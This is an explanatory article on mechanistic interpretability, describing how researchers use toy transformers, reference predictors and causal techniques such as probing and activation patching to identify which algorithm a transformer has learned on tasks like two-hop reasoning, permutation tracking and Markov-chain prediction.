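# Using toy transformers and surrogate models to test which reasoning strategy a transformer implements

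## What toy transformers and surrogate models are

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Its developers choose how it learns, but they do not write the procedure it uses to answer a question, and quite different procedures can produce the same answer. Researchers use toy transformers and surrogate models to find out which procedure a network has learned. A toy transformer is a small transformer that they train from scratch on a narrow, controlled task so that they can examine every part of it. A surrogate model is a simpler model whose workings are known, which they compare with the network or substitute for one of its parts. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

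### One answer, several strategies

Suppose a prompt lists four facts and then asks where a chain ends:

> A → B, D → E, B → C, E → F. Where does A lead?

The answer is C, because A leads to B and B leads to C. Two-hop reasoning joins two facts through an item they share, as here. The facts about D, E and F are a distraction.

A network could reach C by following the chain or by guessing. C and F are the only items that appear to the right of an arrow and never to the left of one, so a network that guesses between them, without using the A in the question, is right half the time. Following the chain and guessing can produce the same answer, but they are different strategies, meaning different algorithms for getting from input to answer.

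Real language models seem to guess this way. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, prompts of this form about biology and other topics, with invented names in place of the letters. Whatever the topic, a single distracting chain halved the probability of the correct end item, and the wrong end item was about as probable as the right one.

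Without the distracting chain, C is the only end item, so a guesser and a chain-follower both answer C every time and get full marks on a test made up of such prompts. Even on the harder prompts, accuracy can't distinguish between some strategies. For example, Guo and colleagues contrast chain-following at one hop per layer with a construction from earlier theoretical work that needs fewer layers when chains are long, and both algorithms give the right answer.

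Agreement on answers is weak evidence of shared reasons in large models too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven language models yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers (measured as log-odds) but only 0.45 between the shifts. Part of that gap arises because good models converge on correct answers. The gap narrows after controlling for the correct answer, and it reverses on questions that both models get right.

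### The parts of a transformer

To tell strategies apart from the inside, one needs to know what is in there. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a toy task, single symbols such as A. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one running vector at every position in the sequence. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

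$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because layers only ever add, the final vector is the original token vector plus the contribution of every component along the way, and researchers can examine those contributions one by one.

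Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then scores the query at position $t$ against the key at position $t'$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The head averages the value vectors using these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at position $t$. Queries and keys therefore settle where information comes from, while values settle what the head copies. When a head gives position $t'$ a high weight, researchers say that position $t$ "attends" to $t'$. In language models of the usual kind a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

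The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the other half of a layer. It transforms the vector at each position separately, and in large models much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen there. After the last layer, the network scores the final vector against every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. A guesser given the two-hop prompt would have roughly equal logits for C and F, both well above the rest.

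### Induction heads

The first well-known algorithm to come out of small transformers was the induction head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found it in two-layer models that had attention heads but no MLPs. It continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C, in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of C now carries two pieces of information: the token here is C, and the token before it was B.
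2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the second B, and matches it against keys that encode the preceding token. The best match is the position of C.
3. The value vector at that position encodes C. The head adds it to the stream at the last position, which raises the logit for C.

The method needs two layers because the keys in step 2 depend on what step 1 has written. Heads in one-layer models used a cruder method, raising the probability of earlier tokens that often follow the current one in ordinary text. This led to characteristic mistakes. For example, a head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". Such errors help identify which algorithm a model uses, because other algorithms wouldn't produce them.

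To test the account of induction heads, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended where the account predicted. This is good evidence of what the heads do but weaker evidence of how they do it, because some transformers can also produce the same behaviour using the vectors that encode position. The model also had no MLPs, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness. Barez and colleagues report that later analyses of larger models treat induction less as the work of isolated heads and more as a computation spread over many interacting features.

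One induction step is not enough for the two-hop prompt, because it would look up what followed A and answer B. Getting to C takes a second lookup, starting from B. The three-layer transformer that Guo and colleagues trained performs the two lookups in successive layers.

### Probing, ablation and activation patching

Most of the evidence about what goes on inside a network comes from three techniques, and a very small example shows how they differ. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with three internal units that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. The first unit holds $i+j$, the second $i+j+k$ and the third $k$. The output is the value of the second unit, and the other two units are not connected to the output. For the input (4, 5, 6), the units hold 9, 15 and 6, and the network outputs 15.

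A probe is a simple classifier, or here a simple formula, that researchers fit to read some variable from a network's internal activity. A probe for $i+j$ succeeds perfectly on the first unit, but the network does not add $i$ and $j$ first and $k$ afterwards, because nothing downstream uses that unit. Probing is correlational, so it can show that information is present but not whether the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that early work had assumed the network did. Probes can also find information in a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance on an untrained language model with random weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

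Ablation removes or neutralises a component, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average. In the adding network, zeroing the first unit leaves the output at 15, but zeroing the second drops it to 0. This evidence is causal because the researcher changes the component and observes the effect. Guo and colleagues skipped all the MLPs in their toy transformer, saw almost no change in accuracy at any stage of training, and so analysed only the attention heads. A null result can mislead, though. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup heads" that take over when another head stops working. In one case it cites, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked much less important than it was.

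Activation patching is also causal, and more selective. Researchers run the network on one input, save some of its internal activity, and paste it into a run on another input. For (1, 2, 3), the adding network's second unit holds 6. Pasting that 6 into the run on (4, 5, 6) changes the output from 15 to 6, while pasting in the first unit's value doesn't change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda give a language-model example that pairs the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". These differ only in the landmark, so if pasting one component's activity from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark or its city. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of itself would instead pick out components that track the language.

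The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting activity from a working run into a spoiled one tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while pasting from the spoiled run into the working one tests what is necessary to keep it. If a behaviour needs two components together, spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component can do the job alone, as with a backup head, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but spoiling only one leaves it intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out the task. The results apply only to the prompts used in the experiment.

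### Toy models and their surrogates

In a large model, the circuit for even a simple task may involve many attention heads. For this reason, Guo and colleagues trained a toy model with three layers, one head per layer, and a vocabulary of 30 symbols. Elhage and colleagues had earlier used the term "toy transformers" for networks that had a simple architecture but were trained on ordinary text. Training on a narrow artificial task also gives researchers control over the data. They can decide which shortcuts exist and easily retrain the network when someone proposes a rival explanation.

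Surrogate models come in four main kinds.

- A reference predictor computes what a transformer would output if it followed one named algorithm exactly. On the two-hop prompt, the reference predictor for guessing assigns ½ to C and ½ to F, and the one for chain-following assigns 1 to C. Researchers can then measure which of them lies closer to the network's actual probabilities.
- Equations that imitate training reproduce the course of learning, using far fewer quantities than the network has. Guo and colleagues used one with three parameters.
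- A program can take the place of a component. If a head appears to attend to the previous token, researchers can swap it for a line of code that does exactly that and check whether the rest of the network still works.
- Learned replacements are additional networks that researchers train to reproduce part of a large model in a more readable form, such as the "transcoders" that stand in for its MLPs.

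*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "surrogate" more broadly, for any explanation of a network, including probes and circuits. It requires whoever proposes a surrogate to specify which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The choice of questions matters because how well a surrogate matches the network can depend on the inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), simplified versions of transformers trained on balanced brackets and code completion matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data but less well on new ones. On the new data, the simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes did better. A claim of faithfulness, meaning a match between a surrogate and the original network, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and whether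 the match is in outputs or in internal steps.

A toy transformer can itself be a surrogate, as when the three-layer network stands in for Llama2-7B. It is an awkward surrogate because researchers first have to discover how it works. Chlenski and colleagues use the word differently, for an open model that stands in for a closed one whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Other authors write "minimal model", "proxy" or "replacement model", without consistent distinctions among the terms, so it helps to check each time which model stands in for which.

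### The order of work

Researchers first state the rival strategies, here guessing and chain-following, because they can only compare algorithms they have thought of. They then design a task on which the strategies behave differently, here by including the distracting chain, and train a toy transformer on it. Finally, they compare the transformer's outputs with those each strategy would produce. An even split between C and F suggests guessing. Consistent certainty about C rules out guessing, but the transformer could still be implementing any algorithm that is always correct.

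To distinguish between the candidate strategies, researchers change the network's internal activity. If the network passes through the middle item, replacing the activity that encodes B with activity that encodes E should change the answer from C to F. They then build a surrogate model that uses only the surviving strategy and measure how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces. Finally, they test the strategy on longer prompts, in retrained networks or in a large language model.

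The sequence is less orderly in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to find a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which changes many components at once to test an existing hypothesis. If the test fails, the researchers probably considered too few rival strategies.

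## Choosing a task on which rival strategies behave differently

Researchers replace the question "Does this network reason?", which is too vague to test, with a list of candidate algorithms that would differ on some input or in some measurement. Before training the network, they write down the results they would expect from each algorithm, because it is easy to find an algorithm that fits the results after seeing them.

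### Tracking shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, made such a list for state tracking, which means keeping up with something that changes step by step, such as a chess position or a variable in a running program. In their task, the network reads a list of permutations (rearrangements) of three or five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each one. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and the list has four moves:

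1. Swap the outer two, giving CBA.
2. Swap the first two, giving BCA.
3. Move the first object to the end, giving CAB.
4. Swap the outer two, giving BAC.

Working down the list like this is the sequential algorithm. In a transformer, it would complete one more move in each layer.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves first. Moves 1 and 2 together amount to moving the first object to the end (ABC becomes BCA), and moves 3 and 4 together amount to swapping the last two (ABC becomes ACB). Applying these two combined moves in turn also gives BAC. A transformer can combine all the pairs in one layer and then join the pairs into fours in the next, so that after layer $\ell$ each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ moves:

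$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}.$$

Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the move stored at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and writing two moves side by side means doing the left one first. A list of 100 moves needs seven such layers, while the sequential algorithm needs 99. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already shown, in theory and in experiments, that shallow transformers can replace long step-by-step computations with parallel ones.

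The parity-associative algorithm first works out the parity of the list of moves, which is whether the overall rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Moves 1, 2 and 4 are single swaps and move 3 is equivalent to two, so the parity is odd and the result must be BAC, ACB or CBA. A network can compute parity in a few layers however long the list is, because the order of the moves doesn't affect it. The network then chooses among the three remaining arrangements by combining moves in pairs, as in the associative algorithm.

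Finally, a parallel algorithm would compute the answer in a fixed number of layers. Such an algorithm exists for three objects but, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, not for five, which is a good reason to run the experiment with both.

Li and colleagues then worked out what probes and patching should show in each case. The probes test whether the current arrangement, or its parity, can be read from the residual stream at each layer. To patch, they ran the network on two lists that differ only in the first move, then copied a layer's activations from one run into the other at every position up to some point in the list. The shortest patched stretch that changes the final answer shows how far along the list the effect of the first move has spread by that layer.

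| Algorithm | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity | Stretch that researchers must patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Correct for one more position per layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays flat | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Correct everywhere after a fixed number of layers | Correct everywhere after a fixed number of layers | The first position is enough up to that depth; beyond it, patching has no effect |
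| Associative | Correct for twice as many positions with each layer | Improves at the same rate, or stays flat | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Correct for twice as many positions with each layer | Correct everywhere after a few layers | Doubles if the two answers share a parity; if not, patching after the parity layers cannot fully restore the answer |

If a network lacks the pattern an algorithm produces, it is probably not using that algorithm. But finding the pattern doesn't confirm that the network uses the algorithm because, as Li and colleagues point out, it might be using a different one with the same pattern.

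Li and colleagues trained networks on lists of 100 moves, in most cases starting from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. It has 12 layers, so a strictly sequential method could track only the first dozen or so moves. They found no sign of the sequential or parallel algorithm, even with three objects. Some networks matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, and probing and patching always gave the same classification.

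The parity-associative algorithm needs more support than the others because Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for it. They may have thought of it after seeing how the networks behaved, in which case it would naturally fit those results. Attention patterns provide some further evidence. In parity-associative networks, certain early heads attend mainly to odd moves, which are the ones needed to count parity. With three objects, the clearest such head favoured odd moves at 90 per cent of the list lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the closest head in an associative network.

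Runs that differed only in the order of the training examples could produce different algorithms, so which one a network learned depended partly on chance. The network's size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by first training it on another task. Networks first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Networks that started untrained always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where some symbols tended to occur together. Training on purely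 random documents had no effect. The difference between the algorithms matters because associative networks generally stayed correct on longer lists.

A candidate algorithm can also imply an exact score. A network that computes the parity and guesses among the arrangements that share it should be right one time in three with three objects and one time in twelve with four. The transformers in Zhang and Li (2026), *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, almost exactly matched these rates on long lists, scoring 33.3 and 8.3 per cent when the parity was right. Zhang and Li also trained a network on only the twelve even rearrangements of four objects, which parity cannot distinguish. It used another property that does not depend on order, identifying the right group of four arrangements 99.96 per cent of the time and the right arrangement 24.98 per cent.

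Changing the order of the moves should also leave such a network's predictions unchanged. Doing move 2 before move 1 in the example above changes the result from BAC to CBA, but the result is still odd. Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier moves in their lists and found that the predictions barely changed once the lists were too long for the networks to track the arrangement exactly.

A researcher who used only the control task could easily miss all this. Its moves act like turns of a dial with eight settings, so their order doesn't matter and counting them is enough for a perfect score. The same kind of transformer scored 99 per cent on this task.

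Designing the task also means choosing how often the training labels reveal the state. Li and colleagues, like Zhang and Li, gave the network the correct state after every move during training. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) presented similar shuffles as Python sessions that print the variables occasionally, and transformers learned the task only when the sessions revealed the state densely. A network that fails with sparse labels may have had too little feedback to learn an algorithm it could carry out.

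### What depth rules out

The number of layers can rule out a strategy before anyone looks inside the network. On a chain of arrows such as A → B → C, a network that follows one link per layer needs about $k$ layers for $k$ links, plus one to attach each item to the item before it. A doubling scheme first connects each item to its successor. The next layer uses the successor's own connection to reach the item two steps ahead, and further layers extend this to four steps, then eight. Two links take three layers under either scheme, so a two-hop question can't show which one a network uses. Sixteen links take 17 layers one at a time but only six by doubling.

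Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that doubling works, using a task that repeats the induction step. Given the letters "baebcabebdea", the network starts from the final a. The letter after the previous a is b, which is the one-hop answer. The letter after the b before that one is c, which is the two-hop answer. Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer with one head per layer that solves the $k$-hop version with a depth of

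$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2.$$

They also proved that depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, under several assumptions:

- The number of hops grows with the length $N$ of the input, as some power of $N$ no greater than its square root.
- The network is narrow, meaning that its width times its number of heads grows more slowly than $k$.
- It stores numbers with a precision of about $\log N$ bits.
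- The "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture is true. It holds that many computers working in parallel, each with limited memory, need on the order of $\log N$ rounds of communication to tell one large ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of half the size.

The lower bound describes how depth must grow with the number of hops, but it does not settle whether a five-layer network, for example, can solve sixteen hops. Sanford and colleagues tested this more directly by training transformers with two to six layers on up to sixteen hops. Those with four layers did well up to four hops, those with five up to eight, and those with six up to sixteen, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate steps of the construction.

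A six-layer network that succeeds at sixteen hops can't be following one link per layer. A 20-layer network has enough layers either to follow one link per layer or to double its reach with each layer, so its success doesn't show which it does. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies the same doubling to search, where each extra layer joins known paths end to end, doubling how far ahead the network can look.

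However, doubling depends on where the facts are. In Sanford and colleagues' task, they are in the prompt, so every position can look up its successor at the same time. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) instead trained GPT-2-style networks to memorise facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and then to answer questions such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. On four-hop questions, patching showed that the networks looked up one link at a time. Changing the first intermediate person had its strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mainly affected layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mainly affected deeper layers.

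Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for this kind of question,

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $p$ is the precision in bits, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question is about, and it covers the worst possible set of relations, not every set. The bound is also very loose. With the 768 dimensions and 12 heads of the smallest GPT-2, at 16-bit precision, it doesn't require a second layer until $k$ passes about 1.2 million. The evidence for link-by-link lookup at four hops therefore comes from the patching, and the theorem adds almost nothing to it.

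### What the training data teaches

A network large enough to implement an algorithm may still not learn it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a directed graph, a start and a goal, and asked for the next vertex on a path between them. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", roughly how many steps the network must search before the right first step becomes clear. Graphs generated by the obvious random method almost always have a lookahead of one or two. Networks trained on such graphs did badly on longer searches, even at a lookahead of five, which occurred in training but rarely. The researchers therefore built a "balanced" training set in which every lookahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. Networks of the same design trained on this set were almost perfect on all the kinds of graph tested.

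To find out what these networks had learned, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and identified those that affected the answer. They then altered the vertices and positions in the input to see what information each of those weights depended on. The results fitted an algorithm they call path merging. For each vertex, the network stores a set of the vertices reachable from it. Each layer merges that set with the set of a vertex already in it, which can double the distance covered. Path merging accounted for almost all the examples in the trained networks.

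As the graphs grew, the share of training runs in which the network learned the task fell towards zero. Wider networks did no better on graphs of 31 vertices, and networks that wrote out intermediate steps still struggled as graphs grew. The difficulty seems to lie in the training rather than in a lack of depth, because the eight layers used in the graph-size experiment could in principle cover 256 steps. The experiments used small networks and one standard training method, and Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger networks, or a curriculum that starts with easy problems, might succeed.

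Transformers can also learn the wrong strategy from examples that are too hard. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on random 20-vertex graphs to predict which vertices are connected. The networks were nearly perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but almost never got a whole graph right when it was made of two separate ten-vertex chains.

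Ye and colleagues explained the failure with a simplified transformer. In each layer, a vertex can attend to any vertex whose known surroundings overlap with its own, and add those surroundings to its own. This triples its range, so $L$ layers can cover paths of up to $3^L$ links. The network was deep enough for the test chains, since two layers cover nine links and the chains were nine links long. But the training set contained many graphs with longer paths, and the network could improve on those only by using a heuristic that treats two vertices as connected if both have many edges. Ye and colleagues proved that training on graphs within range strengthens the true algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it strengthens the heuristic. When they removed the out-of-range graphs from the training set, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

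In both studies the training signal specified the correct output for each problem. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often rewarding only the final answer and letting the model find its own steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) showed in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that such a reward does not determine the algorithm. Their model reads the edges of two separate chains and a starting vertex, then writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns the reward if that end is the correct one.

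One set of weights makes the model walk straight along the chain. Another makes it step backwards most of the time, forwards occasionally and across to the other chain almost never. This second model can take arbitrarily many steps to arrive and still have an expected reward arbitrarily close to perfect. Path length would immediately distinguish the two models, but the reward doesn't depend on it.

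Training nevertheless tends to find the direct route if the data includes enough simple examples, with starting points near the end of a chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that the model then learns to step forwards almost every time, in a training time that grows with the square of the chain length $n$. If every starting point is at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in $n$. The proofs concern a single-layer transformer with simplified attention and partly fixed weights. They also assume that the model begins with a slight preference for going forwards, so they do not explain where it comes from.

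An experiment on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, supports the same conclusion. Ran-Milo and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers to systems of arithmetic equations. It solved 52.9 per cent of new problems at the hardest level after training only on problems of that level, and 96.2 per cent after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. For a version of the task with a single chain of equations, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the question and then computing forwards.

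### Size, test sets, seeds and controls

The network has to be big enough to implement every candidate algorithm. Otherwise, it may learn a shortcut only because nothing better fits, and a researcher could mistake this size limit for a tendency to learn shortcuts. Spare layers can also make an algorithm harder to recognize. Saparov and colleagues' networks had more layers than they needed and often merged smaller sets than they could have, so their internal activity looked less like the textbook version of path merging.

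Too little training data can produce a similar mistake. In Yao and colleagues' larger dataset, the network scored 6.3 per cent on four-hop questions with 50 times as many training questions as the two-hop task used, and 100 per cent with 100 times as many. Anyone who stopped at 50 times would have concluded that the network couldn't learn the task. Starting with easier questions and adding harder ones later reduced the requirement from 100 times to five times.

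Removing shortcuts from the data keeps researchers from mistaking a heuristic for the algorithm they are looking for. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues found in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* that transformers learning to follow chains of simple equations sometimes found shortcuts that failed on slight variants of the task, and that careful preparation of the data could prevent this. To find out which strategy a network tends to learn, though, researchers should leave the shortcut in the training data and test the network on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as Ye and colleagues' two chains.

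Test questions should also combine familiar facts in new ways, because a network can answer a repeated question from memory. Yao and colleagues included every individual fact in training but held back some of the combinations. When they added easier questions to the training data, they removed any test question that contained one of them, since the network could have recalled that part's answer and skipped a step. Problems longer than those in training also check for memorisation, and they can show the limits of a real algorithm. Saparov and colleagues trained a network on lookaheads up to 12, and it also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not longer ones.

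Repeating the training with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples, helps show whether a result holds for the task or architecture in general or only for one run. Three runs, a common number, may be too few. If a network is equally likely to learn either of two algorithms, as GPT-2 roughly was on the shuffling task, all three runs will learn the same one a quarter of the time. Saparov and colleagues used 14 runs for each graph size, which also let them estimate how often training succeeds.

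Random-weight controls address a different error, crediting training with structure that an untrained network would also have. Saparov and colleagues applied their extraction method to an untrained network and did not find path merging, so the method does not find it in every network. Other measures fail this kind of check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's activity into separate features. Automatic scores of the features' interpretability were similar for trained language models and for versions with randomised weights.

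In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial values. They trained only the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input) and the output layer, which turns the final vector into scores. With a width of 1,024, these networks scored 100 per cent on addition modulo a prime, ordinary decimal addition, looking up an item in a list and checking whether brackets balance. The lookup network had attention patterns like those of induction heads, and the embeddings for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Finding such a pattern in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training built the circuit in its inner layers.

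Width made a large difference. At width 16, the frozen networks scored 1.3 per cent on modular addition, while fully trained ones scored 97.2 per cent. A wide random network contains so many computations that the embeddings can often select a useful one, but a narrow network contains far fewer. Researchers studying what training builds in the inner layers should therefore keep the toy transformer narrow, or at least check that a frozen network of the same width fails the task.

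## Comparing a transformer's outputs with known algorithms

The easiest way to test a candidate algorithm is to run it on the same inputs as the transformer and compare their predictions. This requires only the transformer's outputs, so researchers can repeat it for every candidate and at every stage of training.

If the outputs are probabilities, the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible outcome $x$, researchers divide the reference predictor's probability $P(x)$ by the network's probability $Q(x)$ and take the logarithm. They then average the logarithms, weighting each outcome by $P(x)$:

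$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that, on the two-hop prompt, a network gives a probability of 0.9 to C, the correct end item, and 0.1 to F, the wrong one. The divergence is 0.11 from chain-following, which gives C a probability of 1, and 0.51 from guessing, which gives each item a probability of ½. The network is therefore closer to chain-following.

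Putting the network's distribution second keeps the divergence finite, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. If the network came first, its divergence from chain-following would be infinite, because chain-following gives F a probability of zero and the network does not.

### Four predictors for Markov chains

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task for which researchers can write down several reference predictors exactly. The task uses Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A table of these probabilities, called a transition matrix, defines each chain. The researchers draw $K$ matrices at random and train a transformer to predict the next state in sequences from those $K$ chains. The sequences are not labeled by chain.

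*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) is the fullest study of this task. It used ten states, sequences of up to 256 states and a two-layer transformer with MLPs. Each of its four reference predictors either memorises or generalises, and uses the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs. A memorising predictor works out which training chain probably produced the sequence and uses that chain's transition probabilities, while a generalising predictor uses counts from the sequence itself.

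The table shows the four predictors applied to the sequence "a b a b a", with unsmoothed counts. The results for the memorising predictors assume that the network trained on only two chains. In chain X the state changes at 90 per cent of steps, and in chain Y at 50 per cent.

| Predictor | Method | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts how often each state has appeared | 2/5 |
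| 2-Gen | Counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | 1 |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the chain from single-state frequencies, then uses its stored transition probabilities | 0.70 |
| 2-Mem | Identifies the chain from pairs, then uses its stored transition probabilities | 0.87 |

1-Gen assigns b a probability of 2/5 because two of the five states are b. 2-Gen assigns it a probability of 1 because the current state is a, and b followed both earlier occurrences of a. Single-state frequencies can't distinguish the two training chains, since a and b are equally common in both in the long run. 1-Mem therefore weights the chains equally and averages their probabilities of b, 0.9 and 0.5. 2-Mem uses pairs of consecutive states. Four changes in a row have a probability of 0.66 under chain X and 0.06 under chain Y, so 2-Mem gives X about 91 per cent of the weight.

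In general, a memorising predictor computes

$$\hat\pi(\tau \mid \mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)\; T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the current state, $\tau$ a possible next state, $T^{(k)}$ the transition matrix of chain $k$, and $P(k \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)$ the probability that chain $k$ produced the sequence so far. 1-Mem and 2-Mem differ only in how they calculate that last probability.

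For the generalising predictors, Gibson and colleagues smooth the counts by adding one imaginary observation of each state:

$$\hat\pi^{\text{1-Gen}} = \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + 10}, \qquad \hat\pi^{\text{2-Gen}} = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10}.$$

Here $n_\tau$ is the number of times $\tau$ has appeared among the $n$ states so far, $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of times it has followed $\mu$, and $n_\mu$ is the number of times anything has followed $\mu$. With ten possible states, the probability of b after "a b a b a" becomes 0.20 for 1-Gen and 0.25 for 2-Gen. The two algorithms' predictions barely differ after five states, so a test using only short sequences would have trouble telling them apart.

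Gibson and colleagues measured distance as the KL divergence averaged over every position in a sequence. They gave equal weight to sequences from the training chains and from new chains drawn in the same way. The new chains make the test much stronger. On a long enough sequence from a training chain, 2-Gen and 2-Mem both approach the true transition probabilities, but 2-Mem has no correct matrix to look up for a new chain.

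### Phases of learning

Almost everywhere, the network's outputs were close to one of the four predictors. Which one depended on the number of chains and the length of training:

- Early in training, nearly all the networks were closest to 1-Gen.
- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem.
- With more than about 94, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen. If there were fewer than about 7,000 chains, it later drifted to 2-Mem, and so became worse at predicting new chains.
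- Above about 7,000, it should stay with 2-Gen however long training lasts.

Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 7,000 by measuring how long 2-Gen lasted at various values of $K$ and fitting a curve that goes to infinity at that point. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains the network memorised, gave about 5,000.

The lower threshold is much better established. Near 94 chains, some networks developed 2-Gen early, while others that differed only in their random seed did not develop it within 50,000 training steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the memorising and generalising circuits. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state without changing what the network could compute, and it rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by supplying the chain's identity. The upper threshold seems to depend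 on storage capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that produces the predictions reduced this threshold by a factor of ten.

Park and colleagues had identified the same four phases with two tests that don't involve measuring the distance to any predictor. They shuffled the input, as Zhang and Li did with their lists of moves, which should worsen predictions only if the algorithm uses pairs. They also checked whether predictions for a new chain were closer to the training matrices than to an equal number of new random matrices, as they should be if the network is memorising. The boundaries between phases depended on the network's design. When the network was four times wider, 2-Gen appeared only with 16 times as many chains, probably because a wider network memorises faster.

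### Do the internals agree?

Gibson and colleagues also measured how much of the network's attention weight goes to the previous state, how much goes to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and how widely the attention spreads. They measured the spread as $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the attention weights. This equals 1 if all the weight is on one position and 256 if it is spread evenly over 256 positions.

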